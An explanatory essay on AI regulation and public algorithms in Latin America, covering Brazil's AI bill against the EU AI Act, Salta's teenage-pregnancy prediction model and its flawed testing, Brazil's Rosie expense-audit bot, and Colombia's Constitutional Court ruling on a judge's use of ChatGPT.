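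The table compares the two texts where they differ most.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban, with exceptions for victims, grave threats and suspects in listed serious crimes | Ban, with wider exceptions that include arrest warrants |
| Impact assessment on rights | Public bodies and some private users, such as banks | Every high-risk system |
| Systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 training operations | Significant impact on fundamental rights, with no numerical threshold |
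| Serious incidents | Reports on high-risk systems, usually within 15 days | Reports to the sector's regulator, which sets the deadline |
| Copyright in training data | Rights holders can opt out of commercial data mining | Commercial developers must pay rights holders |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of turnover in Brazil |

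Brazil's duty to report incidents is broader in scope than the EU's because it applies to any AI system and includes serious violations of rights and of the democratic process. But it takes effect only once the sector's regulator has defined what counts as serious. The clause on fines is badly drafted because it limits them to R$50 million per infringement "or" 2% of turnover, without making clear whether the R$50 million limit still applies. This matters for any company with more than R$2.5 billion in annual Brazilian sales, since 2% of its turnover would exceed that limit.

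### What changed along the way

Much of the rewriting favoured business. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) report in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that Gomes removed safeguards on mass layoffs, along with workers' right to take part in impact assessments, at the request of the national industry confederation. Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped with the jurists' draft, but they still urged the Senate to pass the weakened text.

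Gomes notes that the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out how risky its system is, went from obligatory to "good practice". This matters because the heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a company that never checks may not find out that it has one. The EU, by contrast, makes a company write down its reasons if it decides that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk.

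The rules on compensation changed too. Under the 2023 version, as the law firm BMA explains, suppliers and operators of high-risk systems were liable for damage regardless of fault. The later text applies Brazil's consumer and civil codes instead, but requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the defendant when proving the case would be too hard for the victim. The bill still gives victims more help than the EU does, as the EU has dropped its planned AI liability directive.

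Online platforms were left off the high-risk list after senators objected that the clause was vague and threatened free speech. On 5 December, the government and the opposition agreed on further cuts. Brasil de Fato reports that Gomes deleted risk to "information integrity" and the democratic process as a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk, though he had defended it in writing two days earlier. He also deleted an article requiring developers of generative AI to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and access to information before commercial release.

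Artists did better than workers. Famous musicians and actors, including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, campaigned for the copyright chapter, and the duty to pay for training data survived. Foreign rights holders who live abroad get paid only if their own country offers Brazilians equivalent protection. The chapter goes well beyond the AI Act and is hard to describe as imitation.

### Does the bill address catastrophic risk?

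People who work on catastrophic risk complain that the bill has no compute threshold, no provision on loss of control and no AI safety institute. Gomes's text contains none of the three, although some clauses come close.

The bill defines systemic risk as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on fundamental rights. Life is a fundamental right, so a regulator could reasonably apply this definition to a model that helps people make pathogens. The definition might stay useful longer than the EU's computing threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. But someone would have to make that argument for each model, and the resulting duties are mostly paperwork. The developer has to document its tests and the risks it couldn't remove, summarise the training data and write clear instructions. Since the article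 on generative AI was removed, the bill has no equivalent of the EU's explicit duty to reduce systemic risks.

The bill's rule on human oversight comes closest to addressing loss of control. Supervisors of a high-risk system must be able to understand it and intervene, and they should give priority to irreversible harm. If oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the rule lapses and the operator must find other effective measures. This exception may be tolerable for a system that sorts emergency calls, but it makes the rule a poor safeguard against a system that people can't control, because the duty weakens when it is most needed. Like the EU, the bill also exempts research, testing and development before release, so it would not cover an accident inside a laboratory.

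Instead of an institute, Gomes's text creates a committee of experts and scientists to provide technical guidance, and lets the ANPD audit systems and accredit outside auditors. These bodies could do some of an institute's work, but nothing requires them to test frontier models. The proposal for a Brazilian safety institute is separate from Gomes's text.

Drafts of the bill put less emphasis on unexpected risks over time. One principle in the original, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), called for preventing systemic risks from unintended uses and unforeseen effects. Gomes's version refers simply to risks and harms. The change has little legal effect because it affects only a principle, but it removed the wording closest to the concerns of the narrow safety field.

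Zanatta and Rielli interpret the clause on harmful behaviour more broadly. They think it would forbid an app that helps teenagers make dangerous substances at home, and the bill does require developers to take measures against banned uses of their systems. But the clause bans systems whose purpose is to induce harm, which a general chatbot's is not, so a court would have to read the clause beyond its wording to apply it to ChatGPT.

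### Two years in the Chamber

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. A special committee held twelve public hearings on it between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025), and lobbying continued alongside them. The industry federation of Minas Gerais complained in a study that the lack of a specific AI law leaves companies in legal uncertainty (FIEMG, 2025). The digital-rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wanted to close a loophole that would let small firms develop high-risk systems under lighter rules and then sell themselves to large groups.

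The Chamber did not vote in May 2026 as planned. On 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, hadn't finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. That was sensible, because any text the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which has the last word on the changes. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026).

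The Chamber did not vote on the bill before the elections. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, and it was still there at the start of December. It doesn't lapse when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate.

Deputies have meanwhile moved faster on narrower bills, so Brazil may adopt several of the general AI law's protections before it passes the law itself. In June the science committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In early December the full Chamber approved special competition rules that could apply to five large American technology companies,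 including Meta and Apple, and the bill now goes to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

### Four neighbours

Peru legislated first, with Law 31814 of July 2023, a short text that promotes AI for economic and social development and contains little more than principles. In September 2025 the government added detail through a regulation that lists prohibited and high-risk uses, as the European model does.

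Chile's government introduced a bill in May 2024 that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the lower house sent it to the Senate in October 2025. Companies would classify their own systems, and the country's new data-protection agency would enforce the rules.

El Salvador's AI law of February 2025, by contrast, aims to attract companies. It sets up a national AI agency, offers incentives to developers and gives them some protection from liability when other people misuse their systems. The law has little in common with the AI Act, so European influence isn't automatic, even for a small country that might be expected to copy a ready-made text.

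In May 2023, Costa Rican deputies led by Vanessa Castro introduced a bill that ChatGPT had written. They had asked the chatbot to think like a lawyer and follow the country's constitution. The bill proposed a regulator and principles such as accountability and preventing bias. These are respectable ideas, but a chatbot trained largely on other countries' documents is likely to repeat the most common phrases in them, and it can't investigate what has gone wrong in a Costa Rican ministry. Deputies could still have supplied that knowledge during the debate.

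### Three ways an imported law can fail

A country that imports a law may have no one able to enforce it. Brazil is better placed than most of its neighbours, with established sector regulators and a data-protection authority, the ANPD, that the government turned into a full agency in 2025. But under Gomes's text, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models take effect 180 days after publication, while the clause on fines takes effect after two years. For about eighteen months, a company could break a ban without facing a fine under the new law. The government also has two years to give the ANPD the money it needs.

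A law may also be unenforceable against foreign developers, however many inspectors the country employs. Brazil's record is encouraging. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, and the authority lifted the order at the end of August, after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out. Later that year the Supreme Court blocked the social network X until it paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. A market of more than 200 million people gives Brazil this power, but Paraguay would struggle to do the same. Even Brazil's power is limited to products sold there. It won better terms from Meta but didn't stop the training, and an order to suspend the development of a model in California would be very hard to enforce.

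Finally, a law can be enforced well against everyone and still miss the harms that matter locally. ITS Rio (2024), a technology-policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, criticised an earlier draft for not addressing jobs or the concentration of market power, which are obvious worries for a country that buys most of its AI from a few foreign companies. The institute wanted separate parts for competition, risk control and innovation. The final cuts on information integrity may have created another gap, although the Superior Electoral Court has its own strict rules on AI in campaigns. Not all of these problems can be blamed on Europe. Brazilian senators themselves removed the clauses on platforms, and they spent more than a year rewriting the text that contains the wide exceptions for facial recognition.

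These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. More staff at the ANPD wouldn't make the bill cover market concentration, and a better list of harms wouldn't give Paraguay any power over Meta.

### In defence of borrowing

Legislators have good reasons to copy existing laws. Other lawyers have already argued over the concepts, which saves time and reduces the risk of leaving a gap. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, for example, resembled the EU's closely enough that in January 2026 the two sides recognised each other's protection as adequate, so personal data can flow between them without extra safeguards.

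Compatibility would bring less for AI, because the AI Act has no similar procedure for recognising a whole country's law. A Brazilian company that sells a hiring tool in Germany must comply with the Act whatever Brazil does. Similar rules at home would still spare it some duplicate paperwork, and Gomes's text lets regulators make mutual recognition agreements with foreign accreditation bodies.

Borrowing a law can also protect a minimum set of rights, which is perhaps the best argument for doing it. A government under pressure from industry may find it harder to abandon protections that a large trading partner has already adopted. Brazil's Senate still cut some protections from the bill, but it kept the rights to explanation and human review.

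The AI Act is still largely untested, however. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Because technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Brazil's senators therefore copied rules that nobody had yet put into practice. The Chamber's delay gives Brazil a chance to learn from Europe's difficulties, but it leaves people without the bill's protections in the meantime.

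Access Now, an international digital-rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks. It reasoned that people hold their rights whatever category a system falls into, and that a company shouldn't be able to weigh those rights against its own interests when it assesses its own product. Brazil's bill partly meets this objection, since the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination apply at every level of risk. But the rights to an explanation and to human review apply only to high-risk systems. If a system that isn't on the high-risk list rejected a customer, she could find out that it was a machine, but the bill wouldn't entitle her to know why it rejected her. She would have to rely on the 2018 data-protection law, which already lets Brazilians request a review of fully automated decisions.

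## Two public algorithms: predicting teenage pregnancy in Argentina and auditing politicians' expenses in Brazil

The government of Salta, a province in north-western Argentina, used software to examine poor teenagers and list the girls it expected to become pregnant. Around the same time, volunteers in Brazil wrote a program to find improper expense claims by members of Congress. Both programs came years before Brazil's senators debated duties for high-risk public systems. Each picks people out of a database for closer attention, but the Brazilian one was a way for citizens to examine the state.

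### A list of girls in Salta

In 2017, mothers under 19 had 4,914 babies in the Argentine province of Salta, more than 18% of all births there, according to official statistics cited in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023). The Eticas Foundation, which works on the social effects of algorithms, reports that the provincial government agreed with Microsoft in June 2017 to build two programs, one to predict teenage pregnancies and one to predict which pupils would drop out of school.

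Governor Juan Manuel Urtubey presented the project at a Microsoft event in Buenos Aires in March 2018. Three weeks later, he said on television that the technology could give, five or six years ahead, the name and address of a girl who was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Congress began hearings on legalising abortion that week, and Urtubey opposed legalisation, as Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023) recount in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*.

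It is hard to say whether the 86% meant that the program was right about 86% of girls or that it gave one particular girl an 86% chance of becoming pregnant. Neither would mean that she was "predestined" to become pregnant. Pablo Abeleira, the technology coordinator at the province's Ministry of Early Childhood, said that the model was almost 90% accurate in a pilot in the provincial capital.

The data came from a survey of low-income districts of that city in 2016 and 2017. Pedace and colleagues report that heads of household gave consent for minors and that the survey reached just under 300,000 people, of whom 12,692 were girls and young women aged 10 to 19. Girls of that age make up nearly a tenth of Salta's population, so a survey of that size should have found more than twice as many. Either it missed a lot of girls or the two numbers describe different sets of records.

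Each record held the girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, neighbourhood and any disability. It also gave the number of people in her home, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant. Surveyors seem to have asked nothing about contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, and they did not seek the same information about boys or men. The working system may have used more data. The Eticas Foundation mentions up to 80 variables, and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that the program also processed data from the national social security agency.

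The model was a boosted decision tree. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, such as whether a home has hot water and how many people live there. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their outputs into a probability.

The ministry received a list of girls with a probability beside each name. Officials never made clear how they would use it. When a journalist asked whether the programme included sex education and condoms, the official in charge replied only that the ministry passed the results to the relevant departments. Even a model that worked perfectly could help prevent pregnancies only if somebody acted on its predictions.

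### What the audit found

Outsiders could examine the method only because a Microsoft employee in Argentina had posted a description of it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory (LIAA) published their criticisms of it in July 2018, according to Hagerty and colleagues. An English version, LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), lists three main problems.

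One is a mistake in how the developer tested the model. Developers normally train a model on one part of their records and test it on the rest, because a model can score well on records it was trained on without being able to predict anything. The Salta data contained far fewer girls who had been pregnant than girls who had not, so the developer used SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic records closely resembling those in the smaller group. This is a common and legitimate step in training, but he did it before dividing the data, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both the training and the test data.

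Suppose a survey covers 100 girls, ten of whom have been pregnant. The developer makes eight near-copies of each of those ten records, so that there are 90 pregnancy records to match the 90 others. He then puts a random half of the 180 records into the test and uses the other half for training. Suppose also that his program has learned nothing general about pregnancy. It memorises the pregnancy records in the training half and answers "yes" only when a test record is almost identical to one of them.

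Each of the ten girls now has nine records, and the chance that all nine land in the test half is about 1 in 500. Nearly every pregnancy record in the test half therefore has a copy in the training half, which the program has memorised. If the developer had split the original 100 girls first and copied records only in the training half, the program would never have seen the five pregnant girls in the test half and would have missed all of them.

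| | Copy first, then divide | Divide first, then copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy records in the test | about 45 | 5 |
| Pregnancies the program recognises | about 45 | 0 |
| Other records in the test | about 45 | 45 |
| Other records it gets right | about 45 | 45 |
| Accuracy | about 100% | 90% |

The same useless program scores about 100% in one test and 90% in the other. Even the 90% doesn't show that it can predict pregnancies, because answering "no" for every girl would give the same score. Accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare, and the ministry would have learned more from the share of future pregnancies that the model predicted and the share of its warnings that were wrong.

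Salta's real model may have had some predictive power, since poverty and teenage pregnancy are correlated. But LIAA concluded that nobody can tell from the published test how accurate it was.

The laboratory also doubted the survey answers. Families often hide a teenage pregnancy, and some end it in secret, which was especially likely in Argentina before Congress legalised abortion in December 2020. If families in one neighbourhood are more open with surveyors than families in another, the model will rate girls from the more open neighbourhood as higher risk. Neither a bigger sample nor a better algorithm would fix this problem, which LIAA calls insurmountable.

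The last problem is that the model couldn't predict which girls would become pregnant in five or six years, which is what Urtubey wanted to know. The survey recorded a girl's living conditions and her pregnancies at the same time, so at best the model could identify girls who were or had already been pregnant. Some of the predictors may even have been consequences of a pregnancy. For example, a 17-year-old's baby adds a person to her household, and a model could treat the crowded home as a warning sign. To make the governor's prediction, the province would have needed to record the circumstances of 11-year-olds and then wait until they were 16 or 17 to see which of them had become pregnant.

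### The ministry's reply

The ministry answered the criticisms when the World Wide Web Foundation asked about them for a study of public algorithms in Argentina and Uruguay. It said that its current model, unlike the one on GitHub, used separate databases for training and testing. That would fix the duplication, but outsiders couldn't check the claim because the ministry had not published that model.

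The ministry's other two answers are weaker. It said the data were suitable because it regularly updated and retrained the model. Repeated surveys of the same girls would eventually supply the missing history, but data collection had begun only in 2016, and in 2018 the governor was already claiming to predict five or six years ahead. The ministry also denied that the database was biased, saying it only wanted predictions about vulnerable people, but hidden pregnancies distort comparisons between poor neighbourhoods too.

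The Web Foundation report gave a false positive rate of 15%, according to the Eticas Foundation. If this means the model flagged 15% of the girls who would not become pregnant, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose one in ten of the 12,692 girls would have a teenage pregnancy. The model would wrongly flag about 1,700 of the others, so even if it also caught all of the roughly 1,270 future pregnancies, 57% of the girls on the list would be there by mistake. The true error rate could be higher if officials measured it with the flawed test.

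The foundation asked the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. Hagerty and colleagues report that the ministry did none of this. The GitHub description later disappeared, although the Internet Archive kept a copy.

Other governments took an interest despite the criticism. The Eticas Foundation lists four more Argentine provinces and La Guajira in Colombia as negotiating to adopt the systems, and FIRN's *Not My AI* (2022), a feminist study of public algorithms, reports that the platform reached Brazil as Projeto Horus. In Salta, the big claims seem to have died down after a new government took over in 2019. No public evaluation shows whether the list helped or harmed any girls.

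### Was the whole platform a mistake?

The same ministry also ran an alert system that sounds much more useful. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Cómo los gobiernos pueden usar la tecnología para combatir la pobreza* describes how a teacher, health worker or Indigenous leader could raise an alarm about, for example, a child with two days of vomiting and diarrhoea. The alert opened a chat between local and provincial staff, a protocol set out who should do what and when, and the ministry followed the case until someone resolved it. Unlike the pregnancy model, this system starts with a sick child whom someone has seen and leads to a definite action.

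Both algorithms raise privacy concerns. In an interview, Argentine officials showed a journalist that they could click on a house and open the file of a pregnant 16-year-old, which covered her medical treatment, schooling and drinking water. Police and priests were among those who could use the alert system. This access may save time when a child is ill, but many girls would not want a priest or a police officer to know about a pregnancy.

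Hagerty and colleagues go further and place the pregnancy platform in the tradition of *puericultura*, a branch of eugenics under which Argentine officials monitored mothers in the early twentieth century in the name of a healthier population. One of the platform's partners was CONIN, a child-nutrition charity whose founder, Abel Albino, has campaigned against abortion and contraceptives. The parallel helps explain why feminists distrusted the project from the start, but it doesn't show that Albino's beliefs shaped the model. Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of his involvement is unknown, and the technical objections to the model don't depend on the partners' beliefs.

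According to their history, Salta did not provide comprehensive sex education in its schools until 2018, although a national law had required it since 2007. A simpler criticism, then, is that the province could have provided it without predicting teenage pregnancies.

### Rosie and the deputies' receipts

Members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies can claim back the cost of meals, fuel, flights, office rent and similar expenses. When the volunteers began, the monthly limit ranged from roughly R$30,000 to R$46,000, depending on the deputy's home state. The Chamber publishes each claim as open data, often with a scan of the receipt, but there are far too many claims for journalists to read.

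In 2016 the programmer Irio Musskopf and a small group of friends and volunteers set out to automate the first reading of politicians' expense claims. They raised about R$80,000 from the public and named the project Operação Serenata de Amor, after a Brazilian chocolate. The name alludes to Mona Sahlin, a Swedish politician whose bid to become prime minister collapsed in 1995 after she had bought Toblerone and other private goods with an official card. The program that reads the claims is called Rosie, after the robot maid in *The Jetsons*.

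Some of Rosie's checks are fixed rules. The program flags a claim if the supplier's tax number is invalid, which it checks by calculating what the last digits should be from the others. It also flags purchases from companies that had already closed, spending above the monthly limit for a category such as fuel, and payments to election campaigns, which the allowance may not fund.

Other checks look for anomalies. For meals, Rosie groups restaurants with similar prices and works out how much their bills usually vary. If bills in one group average R$50 and typically vary by R$20, a claim for R$300 stands out. The program also looks for days on which a deputy has too many receipts, or receipts from places improbably far apart. The volunteers found a deputy with receipts for 13 meals dated the same day.

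A flag doesn't prove wrongdoing. The R$300 bill might have paid for a whole table, which would break the rules because the allowance covers only the deputy's own food, or it might be a R$30 lunch that a clerk typed in wrongly. Volunteers therefore opened the scanned receipt through Jarbas, the project's website for browsing claims, and decided whether the suspicion was justified before writing to the Chamber.

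In January 2017 the team spent a week on this and reported 629 claims by 216 deputies, worth about R$379,000 in total. The average claim was around R$600, and the total was roughly what ten deputies could spend in a month. Some deputies paid money back, including one who had claimed for beer in Las Vegas. The 629 reports were complaints rather than proven offences, and Rosie flagged thousands of other claims that the team never formally reported.

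Under the Chamber's rules, its staff check whether the paperwork is in order, while the deputy vouches that the expense was proper. So a complaint about the purpose of a meal tended to go back to the office that had claimed for it. The team then gave Rosie a Twitter account, which posted suspicious claims, tagged the deputies and asked the public to help check the claims. This put more pressure on deputies than a letter to the Chamber, but the public could see an accusation before anyone had looked at the receipt.

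### From expense claims to official gazettes

The project became part of Open Knowledge Brasil, a non-profit that promotes open data, and much of the effort behind it moved to a successor called Querido Diário. The name means "Dear Diary" and plays on *diário oficial*, the gazette in which a Brazilian government publishes its decisions. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, whose gazettes record contracts, appointments and new rules. Many municipalities publish their gazettes as PDFs on their own websites, with no useful way to search them.

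Volunteers write a small program for each type of site to download new issues as they appear. Querido Diário extracts the text and lets anyone search across cities, so a reporter can find out which towns have bought face-recognition cameras without opening thousands of files. It still covers only a minority of municipalities, because volunteers have to write these programs and repair them when a town hall changes its pages.

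Querido Diário finds documents and leaves readers to decide whether a contract looks suspicious, which avoids Rosie's problem with public false alarms. But a bad contract goes unnoticed until somebody searches for it.

Brazilian governments also use software to collect citizens' views. The federal government's platform, Brasil Participativo, runs on Decidim, free software that began in Barcelona. In 2023, more than a million people took part in a consultation on the platform about the government's four-year plan, and they submitted over 8,000 proposals. The Chamber of Deputies has a set of AI tools called Ulysses, including one that sorts public comments on bills by topic.

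Officials need a way to group so many contributions, and AI can do it quickly, but the grouping affects what they read. If forty people in a fishing village describe a problem in local terms, the software may split their comments among several topics, and a summary may then leave them out. This risk is easier to manage if the platform publishes every original comment with its assigned group, so that the villagers can find the mistake and complain.

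### Who could inspect the programs, and who could object

A ministry and a company defined the problem in Salta as finding girls at risk of pregnancy, and girls in the surveyed districts had no say in that decision. The ministry and the company could instead have asked which clinics ran out of contraceptives or which schools taught no sex education. Pedace and colleagues criticise the project for considering only the girls and ignoring the men involved.

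Nobody elected the few programmers and donors behind Serenata to choose a target either. The volunteers picked expense claims partly because the Chamber had published good data about them, although far more public money goes through contracts. Their choice is easier to defend because deputies hold public office and their expenses are paid with public money.

The two projects differed most in how much outsiders could see. Anyone could download Rosie's code, run it on the same claims and propose a correction. In Salta, LIAA had to rely on one employee's description of an earlier version. In a third case, Chile's government built a system that scores children's risk of harm, and the Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit of possible bias, but the government refused to release the results, according to FIRN. An unpublished audit may help the ministry improve its model, but families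 can't use it to challenge a score.

This secrecy is common in the region. The American digital-rights group EFF (2024) finds that Latin American states increasingly use automated systems in policing and welfare without adequate legal safeguards or meaningful public oversight. Argentina's provinces run schools, hospitals and police forces. *No solo IA en Gobiernos Provinciales de Argentina* (2026), a working paper from the Buenos Aires think tank CIPPEC, describes the provinces as facing the question of how to adopt AI responsibly. The Salta model would be a good place for them to start, since a university laboratory can find its worst technical mistake in a few days.

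The two systems' errors affected people in very different positions. A girl wrongly placed on Salta's list might get a visit from officials and a bad reputation among her neighbours, while one wrongly left off might miss any help the ministry offered. A deputy whom Rosie wrongly flagged suffered some embarrassment, but had a press office and could produce the receipt.

The girl would also have found it much harder to object than a politician would. Argentina's data-protection law lets people see and correct information about themselves, but she would first have to know that the list existed. She could then correct a wrong address or entry about hot water, but she couldn't disprove a prediction about what she would do at 17. A claim about a politician's lunch last Tuesday is either true or false. This is a reason to be much more cautious about programs that predict behaviour than about programs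 that check records, even when both use similar statistics.

### Where civic technology falls short

Civic technology is cheap compared with an official audit, but it still needs funding. Instituto OPS's *Operação Tanque Furado* (2021), another Brazilian citizens' audit, this one of fuel receipts, opens with an appeal for donations and points out that voluntary work still costs money. Donors will often pay to launch a new tool, but it is harder to raise money for servers and repairs in its fifth year, when the first volunteers have found jobs or had children. Unlike a public audit office, volunteers have no budget or legal duty to carry on.

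Projects like these also depend on the institutions they monitor. If the Chamber stopped publishing receipts, Rosie would still flag an expensive meal, but nobody could check what was on the bill. Some Brazilian public bodies have already cited the 2018 data-protection law as a reason to withhold documents. Even with perfect data, volunteers can't compel a deputy to answer or order a repayment, so they need officials or journalists who will take up the case.

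False accusations are a more serious risk than the small sums involved suggest. A deputy can recover from a mistaken post about a restaurant bill, but the same method applied to municipal staff or small suppliers would expose people who have no press office. The project could reduce the harm by having a person check every receipt before Rosie's account published a name, and by making corrections as prominent as the original posts. Both measures would take more of the volunteers' time, which is already what these projects lack most.

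Finally, Rosie can find only what shows up in a claim. In December 2025 Brazil's federal police searched the homes of deputies they suspected of using front companies to divert money from the same expense allowance, through contracts for fictitious or irregular services. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that agents found R$430,000 in cash at one deputy's official residence and that the deputies denied any wrongdoing. A front company can have a valid tax number and charge a normal price, so its invoice could pass all of Rosie's checks. Investigators may need bank records to find out whether anyone provided the service, and in this case a Supreme Court judge had to authorise the police to see them.

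## Colombia: a court sets rules for judges who use AI

On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic boy's medical costs. Colombia had no rules on whether judges could do this. A general AI bill is still pending in Congress, but in August 2024 the Constitutional Court used Padilla's ruling to set limits on judges' use of AI.

### The Cartagena ruling

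The boy's mother, a single parent living in extreme poverty, had asked his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for his transport. She then filed a *tutela*, a constitutional complaint that anyone can bring without a lawyer to protect a fundamental right. A municipal judge ruled in her favour, and the insurer appealed.

Padilla set out the facts, cited the constitution and a similar case, and concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments" of his decision, and copied in four questions with ChatGPT's answers. He had asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant *tutelas* in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. All four answers supported him. According to Courthouse News, he defended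 using the program by saying that it did work a secretary used to do and could speed up the justice system.

Juan David Gutiérrez, then a professor at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, was one of the first critics. In *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), he calculated that the transcript filled two of the ruling's seven pages. Padilla had promised to corroborate the answers, but Gutiérrez found no sign in the ruling that Padilla had done so. When Gutiérrez put the same questions to ChatGPT and asked for supporting case law, it made up the facts of one Constitutional Court judgment and cited another that didn't exist. He also doubted that chatbots would save much time for judges who checked the answers properly.

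ChatGPT's first answer to Padilla was correct that the boy was exempt from the fees, but it based this on Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that Gutiérrez considered only tangentially relevant. The Constitutional Court later relied on two other laws and a decree. A judge who had already reached the same conclusion could easily miss such an error in the legal basis.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

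Colombian judges send every *tutela* ruling to the Constitutional Court, which picks a small number to review. In April 2023 a selection panel passed over the Cartagena case. Two of the Court's magistrates and the national ombudsman asked the Court to reconsider because the judge had used ChatGPT, and another panel selected the case in June.

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, three magistrates of the Corte Constitucional asked whether Padilla had violated due process, either by letting a machine do a judge's job or by giving defective reasons. The constitution entitles people to a competent judge whom the law has designated in advance. The Court argued that this judge must be human, partly because Colombian law requires judges to be citizens and qualified lawyers. A judge who lets AI replace their own reasoning when interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence or deciding the case violates due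 process.

A judge can also lose independence without noticing, by relying on a tool whose training data are skewed. Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, two Colombian rights groups, warned the Court that ChatGPT might favour American or European case law because more text about the Global North is available. Material that the tool invents can also make the reasons for a ruling false and the ruling invalid.

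The Court nevertheless held that Padilla's use of ChatGPT was compatible with due process. It found that he had decided the case before using the program, so it hadn't replaced him. The Court also found that he had protected the boy's privacy by entering no personal data, but had fallen short on transparency and responsibility.

The Court inferred this order of events from the layout of the ruling and Padilla's own testimony. But judges don't necessarily think in the order they write, and a judge who has already decided to grant a *tutela* has little reason to ask a chatbot whether he should. Gutiérrez had called ChatGPT's answers "determinant". Still, the municipal judge had reached the same result, apparently without AI, so ChatGPT probably didn't change the outcome.

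In March 2024 three members of the Court's staff tested ChatGPT 3.5, the version Padilla had used. One repeated his questions, another introduced each question by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and the third posed as a law student. The table summarises the answers that Padilla and the first two staff members received.

| Question | Padilla, January 2023 | Same question, March 2024 | "Labour judge", March 2024 |
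|---|---|---|---|
| Is the child exempt from fees? | Yes, under Law 1753 | Depends on the country | May depend on the disability and the family's finances |
| Should judges grant the *tutela*? | Probably, if the fees harm his right to health | Depends on the country's law and the facts | Possibly, after examining the case |
| Are the fees a barrier to care? | Yes, in some cases | Not asked, by mistake | Yes, if they are an excessive burden |
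| Has the Court ruled favourably before? | Yes, but no case cited | No access to case law; many countries' courts have | Yes, but no case cited |

The Court concluded that the answers vary over time and with the context a user supplies. One run of each version isn't enough to separate those effects from chance, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question on the same day. The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. It said no, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool can identify its own limits. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can be wrong about itself as well as about Colombian law.

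The family gained more from the Court's questions to the mother. She explained that clinics kept trying to charge her because the insurer hadn't told them about the exemption, and that she still had to pay for travel to specialists. The Court ordered the insurer to fix both problems.

### What judges may do and what they must disclose

The Court allowed AI for administrative work, such as scheduling hearings and classifying files, and for searching case law. Judges may also use it to correct and summarise texts if a person checks the result. They may not use it to replace their own reasoning about facts, evidence or the decision, and they may not enter non-public case data into a privately owned system such as ChatGPT. Padilla probably couldn't repeat what he did under these rules, because "extending the arguments" of a decision is hard to distinguish from giving reasons for it.

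Summary will be difficult to separate from interpretation. The rules allow a program to condense two hours of testimony into one page, but that page may leave out the moment when the witness hesitated. A judge who reads only the page is relying on the program's selection of what matters. The required check will catch the omission only if someone goes back to the recording.

A judge who uses AI must say what they used it for and where its output appears in the decision, so that the parties can contest it. The judge must also understand the tool, be able to justify using it and verify the information it supplies. The Court disclosed some of its own AI use in footnotes marking passages that its staff translated with DeepL, a machine translator.

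The duty to disclose relies on judges' honesty and may also discourage it. The Court noted that the use of ChatGPT had come to light only when judges declared it. Padilla faced a year and a half of scrutiny because he was open about his use, and a colleague who pasted in the same text without quotation marks might have avoided it.

The Court's concerns about outdated information and missing references in ChatGPT 3.5 apply less to newer chatbots, which can search the web and link to their sources, making their answers easier to check. Its argument that a judge must be human will stay relevant longer because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

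### How much came from abroad

The magistrates drew heavily on foreign and international texts, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the G7's principles for advanced AI and a UN advisory report. They summarised a 2018 charter in which the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice encourages the use of AI to search case law but urges extreme caution about profiling people in criminal cases. They also cited the EU AI Act, under which systems that help judges interpret facts and law are high-risk. The Court praised UNESCO's toolkit for judges in a passage quoted by GCED Clearinghouse, an education site linked to UNESCO. The magistrates also drew on *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which lawyers had cited cases that ChatGPT invented.

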